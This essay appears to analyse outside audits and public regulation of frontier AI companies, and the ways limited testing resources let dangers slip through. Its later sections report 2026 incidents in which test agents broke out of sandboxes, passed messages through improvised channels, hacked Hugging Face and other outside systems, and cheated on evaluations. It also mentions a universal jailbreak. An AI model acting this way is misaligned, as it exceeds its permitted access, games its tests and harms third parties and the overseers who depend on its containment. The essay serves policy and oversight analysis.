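Anthropic acted on its promise on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and its practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing what they cover. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI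 had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

Anthropic says it looks for four things in an evaluator: expertise, independence, access and freedom to publish. Independence means owning no shares in the company and not relying on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. These stated criteria come close to what Brundage and colleagues want, except that Anthropic still chooses its evaluators. METR's access looks deeper than AAL-1 requires, but the limit on model architecture probably keeps it below AAL-3.

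Other evaluators get less access than METR, which has the highest of three tiers Anthropic is developing. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, has the lowest and needs the company's approval to publish. So if SecureBio decided that Anthropic hadn't tested adequately for biological risk, Anthropic could stop it from publishing that conclusion. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

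### Cost, delay and false reassurance

Several million dollars a year isn't much for a company that trains frontier models. The staff time that audits take away from testing may be a more serious problem. Companies that agree to audits also spend money and time that their competitors don't have to. Brundage and colleagues reply that shallower audits are enough where a mistake would do less harm, and that automation could make the deeper ones cheaper. They want the whole industry to take part so that careless companies don't gain an advantage. That's reasonable, but voluntary audits can't guarantee that every company will take part.

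Delay is a more serious objection. An AAL-2 audit takes at least several months, and if auditors started from scratch with each model, the company might release its next model before they finished. Gomez and colleagues and Brundage and colleagues both propose combining regular governance reviews with extra reviews after major events and automated monitoring in between. By the time a model was ready, the auditors would already know the company and could concentrate on what was new. This should save a lot of time, but much of the monitoring doesn't exist yet. Amodei is less concerned about delay because he wants companies to go slowly enough for outside evaluators to confirm that they have taken proper care.

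The remaining worry is that a weak audit could do more harm than none, because people would trust it. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Large banks get teams of resident examiners with decades of practice. Evaluators with employee-level access also receive as many documents as employees do, and Krell expects six people who must also design their own tests to leave some unread. He would still rather have the evaluators than not, but wants Anthropic to add more as its models become more capable.

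In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described its early work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal pilots, and called for formal arrangements and commitments on access.

Brundage and colleagues take seriously the risk that audits will give false reassurance. Financial auditing, they note, has long had an "expectations gap" in which the public thinks a clean audit means there was no fraud, while the auditors promise less than that. They mainly propose labeling every audit with its assurance level and having the auditors state what they left out and why, including anything the company refused to show them. Readers would then know an audit's limits, such as that six people had seen part of the evidence.

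This answer is weakest at AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues call an AAL-1 engagement an audit, though they concede that it wouldn't qualify as one by the standards of some other fields. An insurer's specialist will probably understand the difference, but a customer who hears that a company has passed an audit is unlikely to ask which of the four levels it was. Brundage and colleagues would have an "auditor of auditors" inspect audit firms' work and revoke the credentials of bad ones, and that body would need government backing.

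## The case for public authority and what the law now requires

No law would stop Anthropic from withdrawing the access it gave METR in October. A company that invites evaluators decides how long they stay and how much they see, and it can change its mind if it runs short of money or a rival pulls ahead. People who want a public authority to check AI companies' testing think this arrangement is wrong for a dangerous product, because a company is most tempted to end an audit when the audit is about to hurt its interests.

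A government can make an unwilling company open its records, order it to spend more on testing, or stop a release if the results are bad enough. Suppose an auditor finds that a company's biology tests needed six specialists and had two. A private auditor can put this in a report and perhaps resign in protest. A regulator with the right powers could fine the company, or keep the model off the market until four more specialists had done their work.

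In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the journalist Shakeel Hashim argued that no frontier developer should be "the one who gets to decide" whether its model is safe to release. Companies that accept audits also have a reason to want a law, as Amodei does, because it would impose the same costs on their competitors.

A public authority can run the tests itself, order companies to hire private auditors, or decide who may be an auditor. Existing laws combine these methods, and most require much less of companies than the argument above suggests.

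### The European Union's code

The European Union's rules deal most directly with what testers need. Its AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice sets out one way to meet those duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must meet them another way.

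Under the chapter, a signatory's management must ensure that the people responsible for these risks get appropriate staff, money, computing power and information. Evaluation teams must also have relevant expertise and adequate resources. These requirements cover much of what a safety testing team might run short of, but if a company judged two biologists to be adequate, the European Commission would have to show that they were not.

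Signatories must also have qualified, independent outside evaluators assess a model unless it is similar to an assessed model and at least as safe, or the company searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. The second exception may apply fairly often while there are so few evaluators.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require access through an API or to the source code. It can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. These legal powers include most of what advocates of public authority want, but it is unclear whether the Commission has enough people who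 can judge a dangerous-capability test.

### Disclosure in California and New York, an audit in Illinois

American states began by requiring disclosure. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Such laws generally make developers assess their own risks and publish how they address them, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither state requires annual independent audits. A company that tested a model for four days could comply with both laws if it followed its own safety framework and described the tests truthfully.

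Illinois went further when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law built on the same template and calls its mandatory independent audit the most notable addition. The details below come from the version the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

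From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the company chooses and pays its auditor, whereas under pooled funding a common fund would pay. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, although the company can forbid note-taking and keep the material on its premises. The audit report must describe any material departures from the rules and assess the company's internal controls. The company has 30 days after the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

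How much such an audit could reveal about a testing team depends on what the company has promised. If the company promises 20 days of tests for hacking ability in its safety framework and the team gets six, the auditor should report a deviation, and the state can seek a penalty because the law requires companies to follow their own frameworks. If the company promises only "appropriate testing", six days may be enough to comply. The law therefore gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. It limits this slightly by requiring a company to publish its justification within 30 days of any material change to its framework, so a company can't quietly delete the 20-day promise.

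The penalties are small for companies of this size. The Senate's text allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. It might worry more about publicity, or about an audit report being used in someone else's lawsuit. The act also protects employees who assess catastrophic risks, which would include many safety testers, if they report a serious danger to the state.

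Two California bills from 2025 dealt with auditors. SB 813 proposed that state-approved private organisations certify developers' safety practices, and that participating developers receive some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency and that the public have a way to report misconduct. Neither bill proposed a budget or staffing level for a company's own testers.

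### The FRONTIER Act

The most ambitious American proposal for audits is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July. It would require an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

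The licensed verifier would have a harder job than an Illinois auditor because it would judge whether the company's safety framework is good enough, as well as whether the company follows it. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the company at the same time, so managers couldn't soften a bad finding first. The company would have 14 days to explain what it will do about any problems, and the verifier would have another seven to give its opinion of that answer. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could order extra assessments at any time, for example to reproduce a result or after an accident.

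If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or use inside the company. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. The Illinois act contains no such power. Even if an auditor reported that a model was about to cause a disaster, the company's main legal duty would be to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

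The bill's standard is much weaker than its procedures. A verifier would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of both. Two competent verifiers could agree on every test result and still reach different verdicts because one expected the model to cure more diseases. The bill does give verifiers a reason to report problems. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to fall below the standard, unless it had reported the problem and the company had ignored its advice. But the bill would protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, with an exception for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, so the risk of losing their licence would be nearly their only incentive to be careful.

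None of this is law, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August, after the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for the committee to take up the bill in September and add language on containing models. In November the Democrats won majorities in both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Trahan is now reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't signed on to the changes. The new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

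The largest change concerns state law. The July bill would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers, and Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. Trahan's outline of 19 November would let stricter state laws stand, but she hasn't released the full text, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. Bills that Congress hasn't passed by early January lapse, so she will probably have to reintroduce hers.

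### Who covers the testers' resources

| Law or bill | Companies covered | The check, and who does it | Start | Maximum penalty | Testing team's resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of models with systemic risk | Risk management and models, by the company, outside evaluators and the Commission | Duties from August 2025, Commission enforcement from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, in general terms, for signatories |
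| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for those above $500 million in revenue | Published frameworks and reports, with no required audit | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same | Much the same | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same | Compliance, by an independent auditor each year | January 2027, audits from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | Only through internal controls |
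| FRONTIER Act (July bill) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | Compliance, by an auditor each year; adequacy, by a licensed verifier for the largest | Audits a year after enactment | $1 million per violation per day, $10 million for defying an emergency order | Only through governance and internal controls |

Only the EU code directly directs companies to give safety testers enough staff, money and computing power. California and New York regulate what companies publish, and so cover the testers' output. Under the Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act, an auditor would assess internal controls, including whether the company has given senior safety staff real authority. A determined auditor could use this to ask about budgets, and a verifier under the FRONTIER Act could also call an understaffed testing team a "material weakness". But neither act mentions how many people, days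 or computers a testing team needs, so an auditor could easily avoid the subject.

### Government testers

Governments also employ their own testers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the larger of the two main groups, with a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. It has no legal power to demand access to a model. Companies give it access by agreement, often before a release, and can ignore its findings.

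The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, works in much the same way with much less money. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. In July 2026 the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told lawmakers that the centre needed more resources to recruit model testers, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*.

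CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The Commerce Department reportedly picked Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, then changed its mind during the hiring process. It then chose Chris Fall, a former director of the Energy Department's Office of Science, who resigned after three months amid signs that the government had sidelined the centre. Testers who depend on companies' goodwill need someone senior to negotiate for them, and CAISI has had little chance to build relationships with the companies.

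The release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 showed how little a government tester can do without legal powers. AISI found that the model was the best in the world at individual hacking tasks. It could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. OpenAI planned to release the model to the public and rely on safeguards to block dangerous requests. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak in six hours. This is a method that gets around the safeguards for a whole range of requests.

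OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside red-teamers had confirmed this. But AISI could not properly test the final version of the safeguards. "All we have to rely on is OpenAI's word," Hashim wrote. He extended the criticism to CAISI and to voluntary testing in general, which he said has limited value if testers can't verify that a model is safe to release and the company doesn't have to listen to them.

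Hashim didn't claim that GPT-5.5 was dangerous, and his detailed evidence came from the British institute, AISI, so it tells us little about how well CAISI did its own tests. The wider point still applies to American testers, because they depend on the same kind of voluntary access. A legal right to test the final version would have closed this gap. If AISI ran out of time, a few more days might have closed it too.

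Other public bodies have struggled to get any access to models. Transformer reports that the Federal Reserve warned banks about the cybersecurity risks of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, then went at least three months without access to the model.

### Slow rules and scarce expertise

The most common objection to public authority is that AI changes faster than law. Illinois passed its act in 2026, but audits don't start until 2028. At the recent pace, a company could release about five models between the governor's signature and the first audit. Legislators may also write rules that don't cover the accident they have just seen. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down dangerous systems. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted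 Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and systems that a company offers to others. It may therefore not cover the break-in, which began inside a test of a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks the FRONTIER Act avoids this problem because it licenses verifiers instead of fixing detailed technical standards in law. A verifier could change its tests without waiting for Congress. The bill would make applicants explain how their methods will keep up with new models, and the government could revoke a licence if those methods became obsolete. This approach works well for test methods but does less to help the office in charge, which would have 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks, licences and model changes before it had much experience with any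 of them.

The office might not have many staff either. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, makes this complaint in its title, and the bill largely supports it. The definitions mention an Under Secretary whom the Secretary appoints, but none of the nine sections in the official summary is about building or funding an office. Companies' registration fees would cover the cost of registration, a small part of the work. The government should probably fund enough regulators if it wants AI companies to pay for enough testers.

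There is also a shortage of people who could do the checking, and AI companies can pay them far more than a government can. The example of Britain's AISI suggests that a government can still hire some of them. Transformer credits the institute with "immense technical expertise", and its staff found that every frontier model they tested tried to cheat on hacking evaluations. AISI and CAISI have also jointly studied the Chinese model Kimi K3.

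Licensing private verifiers would let a government use experts it can't hire, and the FRONTIER Act would allow a verifier to bring in specialist subcontractors. But the largest developers wouldn't have to undergo their first assessment until the government had licensed a verifier with room for another client. If no verifier qualified, this requirement would never take effect. The bill calls for a yearly report on the market for verifiers, which would inform Congress of any shortage.

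### Political control and secrecy

A public authority answers to politicians, who may have their own reasons for helping or punishing a company. By April 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, even as another agency reportedly used its newest model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have to consult the Under Secretary before suspending a model but could reject any advice. A company in a dispute with the White House might worry about that power.

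The bill guards against a Secretary who acts too readily. Each order needs a stated basis and eventually expires. The company can get a fast hearing where the Secretary must justify the decision, which a federal court can then review. These protections don't address a Secretary who refuses to act, and the bill would make the Secretary's orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. Lawmakers who worry mainly about inaction might prefer to give the power to a more independent body. In July the Trump administration reportedly considered an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers, with industry input on its safety standards.

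State laws offer some protection when the federal government doesn't act, but the federal government can also pressure states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill this year that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a state House committee without dissent. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill", and the bill died in the Senate.

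Technology companies reply that 50 sets of rules would be worse than one. Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group CCIA, argued at a debate on 1 December that inconsistent state rules fall hardest on smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His argument is fair for consumer rules such as age checks, but less convincing for audits of frontier developers, because these laws exempt small companies from audits and the states have copied most of their definitions from one another. At the same debate, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggested that Congress find the strongest state protections and match them.

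Companies fear that officials will leak their secrets, while outsiders fear that officials will learn something alarming and not disclose it. To reassure companies, both the Illinois text and the FRONTIER Act exempt sensitive audit material from freedom of information requests. Companies may also redact what they publish, but they must give reasons.

The two texts differ in what officials can see. The Illinois attorney general can ask for an audit report but has a right only to the redacted copy. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary and the federal attorney general could read a licensed verifier's full report and its supporting evidence, and state attorneys general who had opted in could challenge an excessive redaction. The public would still have to take an official's word for what was redacted, but that official wouldn't work for the company or depend on it for future contracts.

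## Whether less time and money make AI safety tests miss more

Most proposals for checking AI companies are based on the assumption that a testing team with more time and money would find more dangers. Simple probability gives an idea of how many more when the dangers appear only occasionally.

Suppose a model has probability p of doing something dangerous in each test run, and the runs are independent. One run misses the behaviour with probability 1 − p, so n runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 1,000, a team will miss the behaviour about 74 percent of the time with 300 runs and about 5 percent of the time with 3,000.

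Usually the team doesn't know p and has to estimate it from a clean result. It can work out how high p could be before n clean runs became unlikely, say with less than a 5 percent chance. That means solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this an upper 95 percent limit.

| Runs | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 behaviour | Upper limit on p if every run is clean | Cases per million uses at that limit |
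|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 97% | 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 74% | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | Almost zero | 0.01% | 100 |

If a system card reports no bad behaviour in 300 runs, the true rate could still be 1%. That would be 10,000 cases in a million uses, and a million uses isn't many for a popular model.

Ruling out a behaviour ten times rarer takes ten times as many runs. At an invented price of $20 a run, 3,000 runs would cost $60,000, a small sum for a frontier developer. But testing for 50 behaviours in ten versions of a model, with 3,000 runs for each behaviour in each version, would cost $30 million, and long runs can cost much more than $20. A company with enough machines can partly make up for a short schedule by doing thousands of runs at once, but extra machines can't shorten a single run that takes a week, or the time someone needs to think of a new test.

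The formula also makes most real tests seem more informative than they are, because runs are rarely independent. A team that runs three thousand attempts at the same ten tasks learns a lot about those tasks and much less about anything else.

### When more runs don't help

If a test can't trigger a behaviour, the probability of seeing it in any run of that test is zero, even if the behaviour occurs elsewhere, so a team could run the test a million times without learning anything about the danger.

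Small changes in the setup can change p greatly. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI measured how often models try to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, the hacking test the agents had been taking. In early experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when a model ran with the software and instructions that customers get. If the rate were 1 in 100 in the bare test setup and 1 in 10,000 in the customer setup, a team with 300 runs would have a 95 percent chance of seeing the behaviour in the first and a 3 percent chance in the second. OpenAI presents the drop as reassurance about its products, and it does offer some. But a team that tested only the customer setup would probably have seen nothing, while the company ran the same model in the riskier setup every day.

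More money can raise the chance that each test run reveals a problem, as well as the number of runs. OpenAI found that the longer its agents worked on a task, the more likely they were to probe the limits of their test environment and to start exchanging messages that they weren't supposed to exchange. It had let some of them think for far longer than its customers can. The difficulty of the tasks mattered too. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22 percent) have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. A cheaper version of the test, with shorter runs and without the unsolved tasks, would probably have revealed much less.

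Anthropic now wants its outside cybersecurity testers to confirm that every task is solvable before they start, because agents that can't complete a task often look for other ways to do it, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). This should prevent accidents, but it also removes one of the conditions that made OpenAI's agents misbehave. A team that follows the advice might want to keep a few impossible tasks in an especially secure environment to test for that behavior.

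### From six months to a few days

The best-known accounts of testing time concern OpenAI and are no longer recent. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into a single week (the Sun Journal republished the story). Three people told the newspaper anonymously that members of the safety team had felt pressure to meet a May launch date, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

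A member of the preparedness team, also anonymous, said the week was enough to complete the tests, though the timing was "squeezed". He had foreseen the problem in April and agreed a fallback plan with the company's leaders. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version the team had already tested. The team spent a few weeks rehearsing and arranged human testers in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse the results. OpenAI denied cutting corners and promised to allow more time in future.

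These accounts don't really contradict each other. A well-prepared team can run every test on its list in a week, and OpenAI spent money to make that possible. But the team loses the time to follow up an odd result or add an unplanned test. None of the people in the story claimed that the tests had missed a danger, and the employees who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass.

By April 2025, testers were getting even less time, according to the Financial Times. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) recounts that eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, said they had "just days" for work that would normally take months. They had had six months with GPT-4. Sources said the expected launch date for a later model, o3, left them less than a week, and one person testing it called the change "a recipe for disaster". Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's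 head of safety systems, replied that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that OpenAI also pointed to automated tools and tests on "near final" models, in effect arguing that testing had become more efficient.

That could well be true, since a fixed set of automated tests might do in a night what took a team weeks in 2023. Comparing the number of days would then exaggerate how much testing has been lost. But the same sources said that some of GPT-4's concerning capabilities were found only after two months. If so, a one-week test in 2023 would have missed them. Testers probably spent part of those two months working out how to test such a model, which later teams wouldn't have to repeat. Automation helps least with dangers that nobody has written a test for yet, which are the ones a new model is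 most likely to bring.

Most of what is known about 2026 comes from outsiders. Soon after the Hugging Face break-in, some anonymous testers complained that they were getting far less time before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. SecureBio's four days with Astra is one of the few figures tied to a named tester. These reports don't cover how long the companies' own staff had.

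Besides having little time, outside testers often share a single connection to the model, and limits on its use stop them from running large evaluations before the deadline. These limits cap n in the formula above. Good tests have also become expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would attack serious unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million.

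One frontier developer dismissed this and told Canal that its model could find new flaws on the open internet instead. That would save the developer a lot of money by shifting the risk to the owners of the software on which the flaws are found.

### The 20 percent promise

Testers also depend on what the company gives them, and the team created under OpenAI's most famous promise of resources lasted less than a year. In July 2023, OpenAI said that over the next four years it would dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and it set up a Superalignment team to lead the work. Both of the team's leaders resigned, and the company disbanded the team, which then had about 25 people.

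Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to half a dozen people who knew the team's work, and all of them said it never got close to 20 percent. The team received a much smaller share of the regular quarterly budget, and senior executives routinely turned down its requests for extra computing power between budgets. One source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment.

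All of Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, supported them in public. After resigning, he wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that the research was getting harder. Five of the sources said the problem got worse after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, which the team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, had supported. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning.

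Part of the problem was that nobody had defined the promise. According to one source, the company never told the team whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or a token amount for three years with most of it in the fourth. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, the work would get 80 units over four years on the first reading and 20 on the second. The promise covered only what the company had "secured to date", so it would amount to a smaller share of the company's computing power as the company grew. If OpenAI had 1,000 units a few years later, 5 units a year would be half a percent of the total.

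OpenAI also promised the computing resources to a research problem and expected many teams to contribute, so it could have argued that other teams' work counted towards the total. The Decoder reported that Altman later renewed the pledge as at least 20 percent of the company's computing resources for "safety measures". Almost any work on making a model behave could count as a safety measure, so this version is even harder to check, though it sounds more generous.

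The Superalignment team did research and wasn't responsible for testing models before release. Its case shows that a safety team can fail to get resources the company has publicly promised, but it isn't an example of a test missing something. A company would find it easier to refuse resources to a testing team whose budget was confidential.

### Counting safety staff

In her March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) tried to count the people who work on safety. According to Mentat's blog post *Safety's rounding error*, she counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4 percent. OpenAI had around 200 of them and xAI two or three.

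Olson calls this a rough estimate, and it is too imprecise to support strong conclusions. Safety work has no agreed definition, and the choice of definition could easily change the total by half. A count of full-time specialists also leaves out engineers who spend a day a week on safeguards, while including researchers who never test a model. The percentage can also fall without any reduction in testing, for example when a company hires 1,000 salespeople. The xAI figure is probably the most informative, because two or three people can't cover biology, hacking and loss of control under any definition of the job.

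A headcount can also change quickly. A count of Anthropic's safety staff would have looked much larger in May 2026 than in March, because in early April the company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It had decided that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Some researchers also left model training to help with security and safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each group had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic disclosed this at the end of August.

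Those 150 engineers are probably the strongest evidence that a frontier developer can staff safety work when it wants to. But they didn't prevent the accidents that followed. Anthropic admits that its security effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all."

### What the companies blame for the 2026 incidents

The Hugging Face break-in was one of several cases in 2026 in which models under test reached other people's real computer systems. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and in August the UK's AI Security Institute reported one from its testing of an Anthropic model. Meta reported a similar incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

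OpenAI's case was not one of too few runs. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack, as Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over OpenAI's nonprofit duties, notes in its account. The test brought the danger out hundreds of times. OpenAI had several chances to stop it before any harm came to Hugging Face:

- In May an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages through an improvised channel and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have.
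- On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI shut the service down, made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

The break-in at Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, while Not For Private Gain argues that the break-in was foreseeable and avoidable. METR and Redwood Research examined the incident from outside, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. Their work therefore doesn't settle what went wrong in May and June.

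OpenAI blames both technical and organisational faults. Some tasks were impossible, the agents were very persistent, and messages from other agents drew them away from their instructions. Training had already rewarded the models for cheating and for probing their surroundings. The leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't understand the significance of the messages between agents. The behaviour also didn't fit the company's usual categories of safety or security incident, so responding to it took people from several specialist teams. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that this was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

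OpenAI's lessons for security and alignment don't mention too few staff, too little money or a deadline. OpenAI doesn't explain why it resumed the tests two days after finding a serious compromise, so it's unclear whether it acted in haste. Not For Private Gain discusses staffing for the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, not for the testing team. It found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, has its own staff to help it oversee the company.

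One of the report's findings does connect a resource, computing power, to the failure. OpenAI already used AI monitors to read its models' reasoning, but mostly for its staff's everyday coding rather than for research. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for training and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools, and the monitoring accounts for the 20 percent computing overhead. The company hasn't said that it lacked this monitoring earlier because of the overhead, and it may simply not have expected trouble in research.

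If staff or monitors look at only a share f of the transcripts, the chance of missing a behaviour with frequency p in n runs rises to (1 − fp)ⁿ. With 3,000 runs, a 1-in-1,000 behaviour and a tenth of the transcripts read, that chance is 74 percent, the same as with 300 runs that are all read. A company that spends ten times as much on running a test therefore gains almost nothing if nobody looks at the extra results. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations as they happened, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

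Anthropic blames its three incidents on a configuration mistake at an outside testing partner, which left internet access open, and on its own reliance on that configuration as almost the only defence. The instructions wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access. Anthropic also blames the models' willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task, and says they may have explained away signs that they were on the real internet. The institute's case differed because its testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

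Anthropic comes closest to citing haste as a cause, though for problems in training rather than safety testing. It says that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments (the simulated tasks from which models learn) faster than its systems could vet them. People had to review and decide on each environment that the automated checks flagged, and faults accumulated faster than staff could filter or fix them. In April the company froze all changes for about a month. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use and returned them to use only after repairs. Even then, some reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

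Anthropic suspects that the remaining faults contributed to the incidents. To test part of this idea, it trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had cheated in or that its reviewers had found vulnerable to cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems to get a better score. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved nearly as badly. The experiment is convincing evidence that training heavily on faulty environments can produce this kind of recklessness. It doesn't show how much a small share of faulty environments affected the models in the July incidents.

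If Anthropic is right, a shortage of reviewers can help make a model dangerous, as well as let a dangerous model through. OpenAI describes a similar difficulty, since the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every task works as intended. Neither company calls this understaffing, but a company that makes more training tasks than its staff can check needs to hire more people, improve its tools or make fewer tasks. Anthropic chose to stop changing its training tasks for about a month.

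The remedies will also take time. Anthropic wants its outside testers to check their environments before every evaluation, and ideally to have the model try to escape at length under close supervision. A tester with two weeks can do that, but one with four days may have to cut short either these checks or the evaluation itself.

### How well the evidence supports each link

| Link from resources to missed dangers | Basis | Strength |
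|---|---|---|
| Fewer runs miss more rare behaviour | Probability | Certain if runs are independent and the test can bring the behaviour out |
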